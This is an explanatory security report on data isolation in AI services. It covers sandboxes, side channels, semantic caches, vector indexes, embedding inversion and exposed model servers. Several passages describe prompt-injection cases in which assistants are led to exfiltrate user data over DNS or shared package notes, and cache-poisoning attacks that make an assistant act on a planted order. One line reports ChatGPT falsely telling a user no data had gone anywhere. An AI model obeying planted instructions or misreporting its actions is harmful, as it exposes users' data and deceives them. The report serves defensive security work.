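Cloudflare says it runs Dynamic Workers, its service for agent-written code, in isolates. It also offers containers for the same purpose. *SideKernel* (2026) lists Amazon's Lambda and Fargate among the services that use Firecracker, along with E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which run agents' code. Researchers who attacked ChatGPT's data analysis tool say it runs code in containers, though their description does not rule out another layer underneath. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* reports that ChatGPT's Canvas editor uses WebAssembly, a code format that web browsers can run.

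Side channels can get past all of these boundaries, at least in tests. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of five sandbox engines, cites a 2023 experiment by Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues in which a processor attack leaked data between Firecracker microVMs. That variant of the attack did not work without the virtual machines. The comparison also lists an attack that uses changes in the processor's clock speed to identify what is running under Docker (a common container system), gVisor or Firecracker.

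Isolates have a similar problem with Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions early. Researchers stole a login token from a neighbouring Cloudflare Worker at up to 12 bits per second, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026). Stealing a 32-byte key would take about 21 seconds at that rate. Cloudflare says it has mitigated the attack and describes new defences in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (2026).

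### Warm sandboxes and leftover data

A new sandbox often needs software libraries as well as an operating system. To run a script that uses pandas, a popular Python data library, the service first has to download an image containing pandas from remote storage. *Readie* (2026) attributes much of the startup delay to such downloads.

Many services therefore keep a warm pool of sandboxes that have already started. This is safe if each sandbox serves one user and the service then destroys it. But idle sandboxes use memory. A thousand idle containers at 300 megabytes each take up 300 gigabytes, while a thousand isolates at 3 megabytes each take up 3 gigabytes. Operators may be tempted to reuse containers instead, but Varda and colleagues warn that this compromises security.

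A reused container may still hold the previous user's files or be running their programs. Emptying the upload folder is not enough, because the earlier code could have changed anything it had permission to change. For example, it might have replaced a Python library with a version that copies the next user's data.

*Readie* starts each sandbox from a snapshot, a saved copy of memory with common libraries already loaded. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this reduced the start-up delay and the total time. If the operator takes the snapshot before any user's data arrives, each user gets a clean copy. *Readie* also warns that letting different requests share live memory can weaken the isolation between them.

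A new sandbox can also expose old data on the storage it uses. In September 2026, Cloudflare disclosed that a new container could read disk data left behind by earlier ones. Researchers at the company Accomplish found the flaw, according to Cloudflare's *How Cloudflare addressed a cross-tenant data exposure vulnerability in Containers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) reports that the data came from other accounts' deleted containers on shared servers. The flaw resembles the GLM-5.3 leak, in which new requests read uncleared memory pages.

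Leftover files can be exposed or overwritten even when each user has a separate container. Until May 2024, all the GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) that a person used shared one container, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. A stranger's GPT could therefore read or overwrite files that the person had given to another GPT. OpenAI has since fixed this.

### How data leaves a sandbox with no internet access

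Most published findings on code tools describe outsiders obtaining a user's data. The outsider usually tricks the user's assistant into sending the data, without crossing between sandboxes, so stronger isolation between users would not prevent these leaks.

One way for code to send data out of a sandbox is through name lookups. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. If the local DNS server does not know a name, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain and runs its server can read data that the sandboxed code has put into the name, and can send commands back in the answer.

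Each lookup carries little data, because a name can have at most 253 characters. If 200 of those characters carry 5 bits each, a lookup carries 125 bytes, so a 2,000-character summary takes 16 lookups.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this attack on ChatGPT, whose sandbox blocked direct connections but allowed lookups. One malicious prompt, which a user might copy from a list of productivity tips, made ChatGPT send out summaries of the user's later messages. A malicious GPT could do the same without the user copying a prompt. In the demonstration, a "personal doctor" GPT sent out a patient's name and medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

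OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

AWS responded differently when researchers found the same weakness in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running customers' agents. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, a summary of work by Unit 42, notes that AWS had advertised the code tool's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external network access". A researcher at the security company BeyondTrust also reported the lookups. AWS called them intended functionality and changed its documentation instead of issuing a patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*.

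An AWS spokesperson said the sandbox needs domain lookups to use S3, Amazon's file storage, according to a news story that longform.social reposted. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a sandbox can find S3 without being able to look up an attacker's domain.

AWS seems to have restricted the DNS lookups since then. An engineer who later tried the attack in every network mode reported on haitmg.pl that sandbox mode had become much stricter but public mode was unrestricted. VPC mode, which uses the customer's own private network, still leaked data unless the customer added a DNS firewall, so customers who followed advice to switch to VPC mode may need that firewall. The OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) classes the problem as a hazard, with no harm reported.

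Filters that allow only approved domains can also fail. The security startup AIR got data past such a filter in Vercel Sandbox by exploiting the way servers handle digital certificates, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a malicious document gave an attacker a live connection to the victim's chat. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) shows the attacker sending prompts, reading the replies and choosing what to ask next, with access to the victim's Microsoft 365 data.

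### When the sandbox has too many rights

The damage from any of these leaks depends on what the code can read. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit can include full access to the customer's stored secrets and to DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. The role can also read every S3 storage bucket in the account.

*Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a second way to obtain such rights. AgentCore runs agents in microVMs, each with a metadata service like the one Wiz used at Hugging Face. The service did not require a session token, so an attacker who tricked an agent's software into fetching an internal address could steal the agent's cloud credentials.

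Both problems expose an AWS customer's data, but neither lets one customer read another's. However, that customer may be a company whose assistant serves thousands of people. If the company runs all their code under one broad role, one person's code could read everyone's files, even if each session has its own microVM. The company can prevent this by giving each session a role that can access only that user's data.

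### Has anyone reached another user's sandbox?

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 appear to describe one case, involving ChatGPT, in which a user of an assistant's code tool reached another user's data. Platforms that rent out sandboxes add two more cases, the leftover disks and the Spectre attack at Cloudflare. Researchers found all three, and no thefts are known. A talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) also described a leak between ChatGPT customers through shared infrastructure, but this may be the same ChatGPT flaw.

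Check Point Research published the ChatGPT case on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT's containers could not connect to each other or directly to the internet, so OpenAI let them install software from an internal package service that all accounts shared. Containers could also attach notes to a package on this service, and any other container could read them. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point wrote a note from one account and read it from another moments later. Longer data could be split across several notes.

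An attacker could leave a task in a note, but the victim's assistant looked for it only when told to, so the victim had to use a prompt from the attacker or open a conversation the attacker had shared. ChatGPT then carried out the task with the victim's permissions and wrote the result into another note for the attacker to collect. In Check Point's test, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account within a single reply.

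The victim saw a normal answer. The only clue was a label beside it, which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the data, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). How much an attacker could take depended on which apps the victim had connected, but even with none connected, the attack could expose the conversation and its files.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the package service offline. Putting each user in a microVM would not have stopped this attack, because the microVMs would still have shared the service. The containers only needed to download packages, so removing their permission to write notes would have closed the channel without slowing anyone's code.

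## Can shared search indexes and answer caches mix up users' data?

An assistant that answers questions about a company's files first has to find the right passages. It usually does this with embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that an embedding model produces from text. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of how close two vectors *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

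similarity = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each text were represented by only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

A vector database stores an embedding for each passage and returns the passages nearest to a question. The assistant then adds those passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A semantic cache runs the same kind of search on earlier questions. If a new question is close enough to an old one, the cache returns the old answer without running the model.

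Shared search indexes and answer caches both find records by similarity, which does not determine who may see them. For example, two companies' salary tables have similar embeddings because they cover the same subject, so a separate filter has to keep each company's table out of the other's results. If that filter is missing or wrong, the search still returns matches that look good, without crashing.

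### One index or many?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways vector databases separate tenants, including namespaces, partition keys and the access rules of an ordinary database. An operator can also run a separate database for each tenant. These methods differ mainly in how much data a single programming mistake can expose.

| Method | What keeps tenants apart | What one mistake can expose | Cost |
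|---|---|---|---|
| A database per tenant | Separate storage and passwords | One other tenant's data, if the application connects to the wrong database | Highest, because idle databases also use resources |
| A namespace per tenant | Each search covers one named section of a database | One other tenant's data, if the application names the wrong section | Lower |
| A metadata filter | A label on every record and a condition in every query | All tenants' data, if a query leaves out the condition | Lowest |

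An operator can make the metadata filter safer by having the database add the tenant condition to queries itself. PostgreSQL can do this with row-level security, which also works for vectors stored through its pgvector extension. If a developer then forgets the condition in a query, it won't expose other tenants' data, as long as the application passes the correct tenant to the database.

Separate databases work well for separate companies but not for the staff of one company, whose permissions overlap. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that every combination of roles would need its own index to hold only permitted records. Ten roles have 1,023 possible combinations. The paper recommends separate partitions for people who can read little and one filtered index for people who can read a lot.

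### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose a user may read 1% of the passages in an index, and the assistant wants the ten best of those. If the database searches first and removes the unreadable passages afterwards, the ten nearest passages will include a readable one in only about one search in ten. The database would have to fetch about 1,000 passages to end up with ten readable ones. These figures assume that the readable passages are spread evenly. In practice, salespeople mostly ask about sales, and the passages they may read are likely to cover that subject, so more of their results would be readable.

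Filtering after the search also brings forbidden passages into the application, where a bug or a log can expose them. Putting those passages in the prompt and telling the model not to reveal them is even riskier, because a model can repeat anything in its prompt.

If the database filters first, it searches only the 10,000 passages the user can read, and the others never leave the database. But vector databases are fast because they follow prebuilt links between neighbouring vectors, and in a shared index most of those links lead to passages the user cannot read. A filtered search therefore takes longer or misses relevant passages.

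A filter that correctly hides documents can still reveal that they exist. An employee who asks for ten results about a takeover and gets seven can infer that three of the nearest passages were hidden. If the results keep their original rank numbers and start at 4, the employee can also tell that the hidden passages matched better than any of those shown. Many systems also use keyword search, which gives rare words more weight. If that search counts words across all tenants, its scores can reveal how common a word is in other companies' files. To avoid these leaks, the service can keep fetching until it has ten results the employee is allowed to see, renumber them, and count words separately for each tenant.

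Permissions also go out of date. An index usually holds a copy of each document's access list and refreshes it periodically. If a manager removes someone from a project at 9 a.m. and the index updates at midnight, the assistant can show that person project documents for another 15 hours. The operator can prevent this by checking each result's permissions in the original file system just before using it. A search that returns ten results needs only ten quick checks, even if the index holds a million documents. Someone who has just gained access still has to wait for the update, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose any data.

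### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot failed a related check in early 2026. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them. Because of a code error, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected. However, sent emails often quote the messages they answer.

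Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. The fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February, according to TechInformed. The public notices did not include the number of organisations or emails involved.

*Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible because sent emails and drafts are normally in the user's own mailbox, so the bug does not seem to have carried data from one user to another. But an access rule that was switched on did not apply to two folders, and a similar gap in a rule that separates users would be an isolation failure.

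*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) describes a test, run after the fix, that asked Copilot about an invented project mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. This reply is harmless when the user owns the email, but in a search across other people's documents it would confirm that the project exists.

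### Can someone turn a stolen vector back into text?

Some companies keep documents in one system and only their embeddings in another, which may be less well protected or accessible without a login. An attacker can often recover text from the embeddings, even though they look like meaningless numbers. This is called embedding inversion.

The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a language model to guess the text from its vector, computes the vector of the guess, and revises the guess to bring its vector closer to the original.

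Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the vec2text attack to commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The OpenAI model had the highest exact-recovery rate in every category, but the researchers warn that another attack might rank the models differently.

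These texts were about one sentence long. Search indexes often store whole paragraphs, which should be much harder to recover word for word. However, an attacker may not need every word. This test counts a reconstruction with wrong grammar as a failure even if it correctly reveals a patient's illness.

Newer attacks need less preparation. ALGEN (2025) uses a small number of leaked vectors and the ability to send text to the embedding model that produced them. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked examples to learn from, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), but it still has to query the model. Anyone with an account can query a commercial embedding model. vec2vec (2025) does not need to query the model. It uses a large collection of the unknown model's vectors to learn how to translate them into a known model's vectors.

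Adding random noise to the vectors makes inversion harder but also distorts the meaning that the search relies on. Another proposed defense is to multiply every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling the vector back to length 1. If the secret number is 5, for example, (0.8, 0.6) becomes (4, 3), and dividing by its length, which is also 5, restores the original.

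It is safer to protect embeddings as carefully as the documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving the vector database its own access rules and an isolated network, and separately protecting the list that links each vector to its document.

### How a cache returns someone else's answer

Unlike a prefix cache, a semantic cache reuses the answer itself, so a wrong match can hand one user's text directly to another.

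Suppose a hospital's assistant uses each patient's login to look up appointments. Anna asks, "When is my next appointment?" The assistant replies, "Tuesday at 10, in the oncology department," and the cache stores the question and answer. The cache reuses an answer if the similarity is at least 0.8, the default in GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache. Three other patients then ask questions, with these invented similarities:

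| Next question | Similarity to Anna's | What the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: "When do I next see the doctor?" | 0.91 | Anna's appointment |
| Carla: "When is my next appointment?" | 1 | Anna's appointment |
| Dan: "How do I cancel an appointment?" | 0.74 | A new answer |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 would protect Anna from Ben but not from Carla, who used exactly the same words. No threshold can solve this, because the answer depends on who is logged in, which the question doesn't include.

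Thresholds are also unreliable when the answer depends only on the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer while barely moving the question's vector. If a wrong match scores higher than a right one, every threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one.

There seem to be no confirmed public reports of a semantic cache giving a customer someone else's personal answer. But such a leak would be easy to mistake for a hallucination, just as it is with the bugs that return other customers' text.

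### Guessing what another user asked

An attacker can also use a semantic cache's response time to learn whether someone has already asked a similar question, even if the answer contains nothing private. A cached reply arrives within a fraction of a second, while a new one can take several seconds. This gap is far larger than the one a prefix cache produces, and the attacker does not have to guess the exact wording of the earlier question.

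Song and colleagues tested this on a local chatbot that used GPTCache with its default settings. The simulated victim asked for help planning a meeting about a patient with a certain illness. The attacker wanted to know whether a particular name and illness, such as Alice and heart disease, had appeared together. The victim worded the request in different ways and also sent other requests, some with the same name or the same illness.

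The attack detected 407 of 500 matching requests (81.4%) with one guess per round and 477 (95.4%) with five differently worded guesses. The average false-positive rate was 5.6%, but this includes requests on unrelated subjects, which were easy to rule out. When the victim had asked about Alice and a different illness, the attack wrongly reported a match 15.2% of the time.

That error matters if the attacker wants to find out Alice's illness and already knows that someone asked about her. If ten illnesses are equally likely, a match for heart disease is correct only about 41% of the time. The attack is better at showing that someone asked about Alice's health than at identifying the illness.

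As with prefix caches, the attacker's own guesses enter the cache. Song and colleagues therefore cleared GPTCache between rounds by sending 1,000 unrelated requests, enough to fill it at its default size. A larger cache would take more requests to clear.

As a defence, Song and colleagues replaced names, email addresses and other personal details with placeholders before searching the cache, then put them back into the answer. This added about 6 milliseconds to a cached reply that took 140 milliseconds. An attacker could still learn that someone had asked about heart disease, but not that the question concerned Alice. The method depends on the software recognising every personal detail, and it would not have helped Anna, whose question contained none.

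### Planting false answers

A user can also put false answers into a shared cache. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, sent a popular question along with extra text that steered the model towards a false answer. The combined request was similar enough to the plain question that the cache returned the false answer to later users who asked only the question.

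The attack worked in 76% to 93% of attempts on semantic caches from Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, depending on the service and the type of extra text. The attacker did not need to know which embedding model the service used. In GPTCache, an average of 95.7% of reworded versions of the question also returned the false answer.

The cloud companies offer these caches as components that customers add to their own applications, so a false answer would reach users of one application, not everyone on Azure. It might also not last long, because Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default, and the researchers used the same limit for Amazon and Microsoft. To keep one false answer cached all day, an attacker would have to send at least 8,640 requests. A program could easily send that many, but an operator could easily notice them if they all came from one account.

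Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, went further and made unrelated questions match. Their software, CacheAttack, searches for a string of words that moves a malicious prompt's vector close to that of an ordinary question. Adding the string raised the share of ordinary questions that returned the attacker's entry from zero to 86.9% in GPTCache, 80.6% in Amazon's service and 88.3% in Microsoft's.

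Mixing up users' data is more dangerous when the cache stores actions as well as text. In one demonstration, an attacker's request left an order to sell 5,000 shares in a financial assistant's cache. When another user asked about market news, the cache returned the order, and the assistant sold shares from that user's account.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, also planted answers in GPTCache, with a 75% success rate at a threshold of 0.8. GPTCache's developers acknowledged the problem and adopted some of the proposed defences.

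### Can the service detect a false answer?

Before returning a cached answer, a service can compare it with the start of a new one. In *LaCache* (2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues use a small model to write the first 20 tokens of a new answer. If these differ too much in meaning from the start of the cached answer, the service ignores the cached answer.

Without this check, 79% to 95% of the successfully planted answers reached users who asked the target question. With it, 0% to 4% did in the main tests, and 14% did in a harder variant that used invented background information. The check also rejected some good matches, lowering the hit rate for harmless rewordings from 95–100% to 85–93%. The researchers estimate that the cache kept 73% to 97% of its savings.

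An attacker can get around the check by making the model give the correct answer first and the harmful text afterwards. This succeeded in 17% of attempts, although the resulting output often contradicted itself.

The method in *Similarity Is Not Validity* removes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest becomes more similar to the new question. If it does, and the removed part also influenced the stored answer, the stored question probably contained steering text. The method blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of planted entries, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Checking each match took at most 0.11 milliseconds and didn't require running a model.

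Neither method is likely to protect Anna. Her stored question contains no steering text, so there is nothing suspicious to remove. LaCache would compare "Your next appointment is on Tuesday" with "Your next appointment is on Friday", whose embeddings are almost the same.

### What separate caches cost in hits

To keep customers apart, a semantic cache has to check two conditions before it reuses an answer:

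same tenant, and similarity ≥ threshold

The first condition has to be an exact comparison. A salt is enough to separate prefix caches, but it works poorly here because adding a few words to a question changes its embedding only a little. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* tested adding a secret string to every question before the cache calculated its vector, and this reduced the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. Adding the customer's name to the question would probably leak just as much.

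The more finely an operator divides the cache, the fewer questions it can answer. Suppose ten companies with 100 employees each use the same assistant, and every employee asks once how to reset a password. If entries never expire, one shared cache answers 999 of the 1,000 questions, ten company caches answer 990, and 1,000 personal caches answer none. Personal caches stop all leaks between users but remove most of the benefit, since people rarely ask the same thing twice, as Wu, Wang and colleagues note. A cache per company loses only nine hits in this example, and many of those would have been wrong anyway because companies have different procedures.

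No one seems to have published measurements of this loss from a real service. The blog post *Semantic Caching for LLMs* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives typical hit rates of 10% for open-ended chat and 70% for structured question-and-answer systems. An operator of an open-ended chatbot therefore has less to lose from separating users.

Within a company, the cache should also leave out personal answers. A simple rule is to store an answer only if the assistant wrote it without using anyone's account, private files or earlier conversations. The cache would not store Anna's appointment, but it could still give every patient the answer to Dan's question about cancelling. Applications that mostly look up personal records would get few cache hits under this rule, but most of the hits they lose would have leaked someone's data.

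Some answers rely on documents that only some staff can read. The cache can store the names of those documents with the answer and, before reusing it, check whether the new user may read all of them. This also covers people who have lost access since the cache stored the answer. The check takes a few lookups and blocks cache hits only for people who should not see the answer.

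## Why are so many self-hosted model servers open to the internet?

Some people and companies run an open model on their own computers to avoid sharing an AI service with strangers. But a small setup mistake can let anyone on the internet use the model without an account. The usual tools make this mistake easy because they work without a login, which is convenient on a private machine but dangerous if the machine can be reached from the internet.

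### How one setting publishes a server

A server program listens for connections at certain addresses. If it listens only at 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, it receives connections only from the computer it runs on. The setting 0.0.0.0 makes it listen at all the computer's addresses.

Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has a local API that requires no login, but after installation it listens only on localhost. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how owners undo this protection. Someone who wants to use the model from a second computer changes a setting called OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0. The second computer can then connect, but so can anyone else who can reach the machine, which may include the whole internet if it is a rented server with a public address.

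Containers cause the same problem in a less obvious way. Ollama's Docker example opens the program's port on all addresses. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not protect the server, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw. Ollama's documentation also shows how to allow remote access through programs such as nginx, but these examples only forward requests, so the owner has to add a login.

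Another company's product can also undo the safe default. NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw exposed Ollama's login-free API in one of its Windows setups, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). Ollama normally checks which website a request comes from. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could defeat this check once Ollama listened beyond localhost. The page could then give the model hidden instructions, which would affect every later conversation.

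vLLM and SGLang usually serve applications on other machines, so they have to listen on a network. Both can require a key, but only if the operator sets one. Even a required key is useless if everyone knows it. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that forwards requests to paid AI services, has an example administrator key, "sk-1234". Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted it, as The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports. Anyone who tried that key could get at the owner's keys for those services.

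### How many open servers are there?

Researchers count open servers by contacting addresses across the internet and checking whether the reply looks like Ollama's. Cisco and insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers one day of the company's own scans, and SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, covers 293 days. Cornelißen reports a newer scan by the security company Rapid7, and NewMaxx (2026) gives an estimate by another company, Cyera, in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*.

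| Date | Counted by | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco | Shodan search | 1,139 |
| September 2025 | Censys | One day of scans | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| January 2026 | SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days of scans | 175,108 |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| May 2026 | Cyera | Estimate | About 300,000 |
| 10 November 2026 | Rapid7 | One scan | 7,675 |

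The count of 175,108 is high partly because it includes every host seen over almost ten months. Of those hosts, 36% appeared only once. Many home connections also change address, so a computer that gets a new address every month could count as ten hosts. About 23,000 hosts appeared repeatedly and produced most of the observations. That is close to the larger one-day counts, so the number of servers open at any moment is probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands. Cyera's figure is hard to reconcile with this unless it also covers a long period.

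Honeypots, fake servers that security companies run to record what attackers do, also inflate the counts. Censys suspected them because over 70% of the Ollama hosts in one large Amazon network were running at least 49 different services, which is unusual for a real server. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which halved the total. Other scans miss servers because they check only the usual port, 11434. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found used a different port.

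insecurestack ran the same Shodan search as Cisco seven months later and found 22 times as many servers. It argues that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but that this alone cannot explain the whole increase. It probably explains most of it, because Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in the month when Cisco found 1,139. A figure from Censys is a better guide to growth: Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that increase over nine months, for AI tools of all kinds. Rapid7's lower count in November doesn't show that exposure has since fallen, because the companies filter their results differently.

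A reply to a scan also doesn't prove that a stranger can use the model. Most scans only read the list of installed models. To test whether a model can be used, a researcher has to send it a prompt, which uses someone else's computer without permission. Censys sent two short questions to the 10,600 servers it found, and about one in seven answered at least one. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* summarises another survey, in which 31% of more than 5,200 Ollama servers answered a prompt. The rest may have been decoys, or may have been too slow or broken to answer.

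*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login at the web-server level. Some of the others may still have rejected a prompt.

### What an open server gives away

A stranger can use the owner's hardware for free, and the owner may also pay for the stranger's use of models that run elsewhere. Rapid7 found that 79% of open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed in on the server, a stranger could use that account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in.

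Ollama's API also lets visitors download models to the server, delete them, or create new ones with custom instructions. insecurestack confirmed on its own machine that deleting a model required no credentials. A visitor who replaces a model can change the answers its real users get. If those users run an agent that acts on the answers, the replacement model might cause it to run harmful commands on their computers.

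Ollama does not normally show visitors other people's prompts, but llama.cpp, another program for running open models, can. Its server's debugging page, /slots, displays the text it is processing or has just processed. The documentation strongly advises against enabling this page in production.

UpGuard (2025) found about 400 exposed llama.cpp servers in March 2025, and 117 of them let anyone read the page that displays prompts. Fifty showed the same standard physics test question, and 44 showed no prompt at all. The longest prompts came from three sexual roleplay chatbots. UpGuard checked two of these once a minute for a day and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children. It found no company data. The leak was therefore small, but a business that made the same mistake would expose whatever its staff typed.

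NewMaxx describes a flaw in old versions of Ollama, called Bleeding Llama, that let an outsider read parts of the server's memory with three requests. The memory could contain access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 in February 2026, more than two months before Cyera published it, but an owner who does not know that a server is public may not hurry to update it.

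It is less clear how often an open server gives outsiders access to a company's tools or documents. SentinelOne found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions such as running code, and considered this the most serious risk. However, the tool-calling label only describes what the model can do. The application that calls the model normally carries out the actions, and a scan of the model server cannot show whether such an application exists. In Rapid7's scan, 28% of the servers had embedding models. Rapid7 suspects that many of these belong to systems that search internal documents, but did not test this.

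The weights are rarely secret, because most open servers run models that anyone can download. They matter if a company has fine-tuned a model on private data.

### SGLang without a key

SGLang is a more serious case because companies use it to serve large numbers of customers. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a note on six vulnerabilities. Most required no login:

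- If the operator had set no key, an outsider could make the server send out all its model weights.
- The function that loads LoRA adapters could run an attacker's code.
- The server fetched images from any address in a request, so an attacker could use it to read local files or reach internal services.
- The function that updates a model's weights could run code hidden in a file from Hugging Face.
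- If the operator had set only an administrator key, a status page revealed the server's keys.
- An optional debugging tool could also let requests run code.

An attacker who can run code on the server can read every user's prompts. Setting a key would therefore protect much more than computing time, but the flaw in the status page shows that operators also have to know what each key protects.

CERT/CC had tried and failed to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers, and no fixes were available when it published the note. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle, the file format that can contain programs, but SGLang still used it by default for communication between its processes. CERT/CC advised operators to keep the server away from untrusted networks and disable functions they did not need.

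### Who is using the open servers?

Rapid7 found signs of unauthorized activity on 4,209 of the 7,675 Ollama servers, or 54.8%. The most common were models with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", apparently markers that someone had left to test whether the server accepted commands. Some dated from June and were still there in November. On 55 servers, model names contained paths to password files and other sensitive data. The markers show that strangers could change these servers, but Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that the survey did not establish whether anyone had stolen data or used an owner's cloud subscription.

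Honeypots show more closely what visitors try to do. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, or about 1,100 per decoy per day. The first malicious request arrived within five hours.

| What visitors did | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Listed models and checked versions | 76.5% |
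| Looked for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% |
| Attacked unrelated software | 6.4% |
| Used the model | 5.8% |
| Tried to change models or settings | 0.7% |

Many of the visitors who used the model were testing it. A common prompt was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with new numbers each time so that a decoy could not pass by returning a stored answer. Someone who wants to resell access would need such a test.

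There is already a market for that access. In January 2026, after their honeypots had recorded 35,000 attack sessions, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security described an operation they called Bizarre Bazaar. One group of machines searched for open AI servers, and a second checked that the servers worked. Techzine reports that a marketplace called silver.inc then resold access to more than 30 AI providers at reduced prices. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, mrdecentralize gives the discount as 40% to 60%.

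Open gateways are especially valuable to resellers because they lead to expensive commercial models. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. In one of the two main campaigns, attackers tried more than 70 model names to find gateways that would give them access to paid models, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* dates 80,469 of the sessions to a 12-day period. A few busy attackers can therefore produce most of such a total, and attacks on honeypots don't show how many real owners have lost money.

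Some attackers use the models they hijack to attack others. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that an AI agent sent its complete instructions to a decoy server run by the security company Symantec. The model was to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of a real server would have paid for the computing, and the attacks would have been harder to trace. But the attackers had to send their prompts to a server they didn't control, and the decoy recorded them.

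### Should the software be safe by default?

Ollama's API works as documented, so some people consider an open server the owner's mistake. The security company Tenable disagrees, and its scanning software rates the severity of Ollama access without a login as 10 out of 10. insecurestack puts the immediate responsibility on hosting companies such as Hetzner, Contabo and OVH, which promote self-hosted AI with tutorials and one-click installation without adequately explaining the risks.

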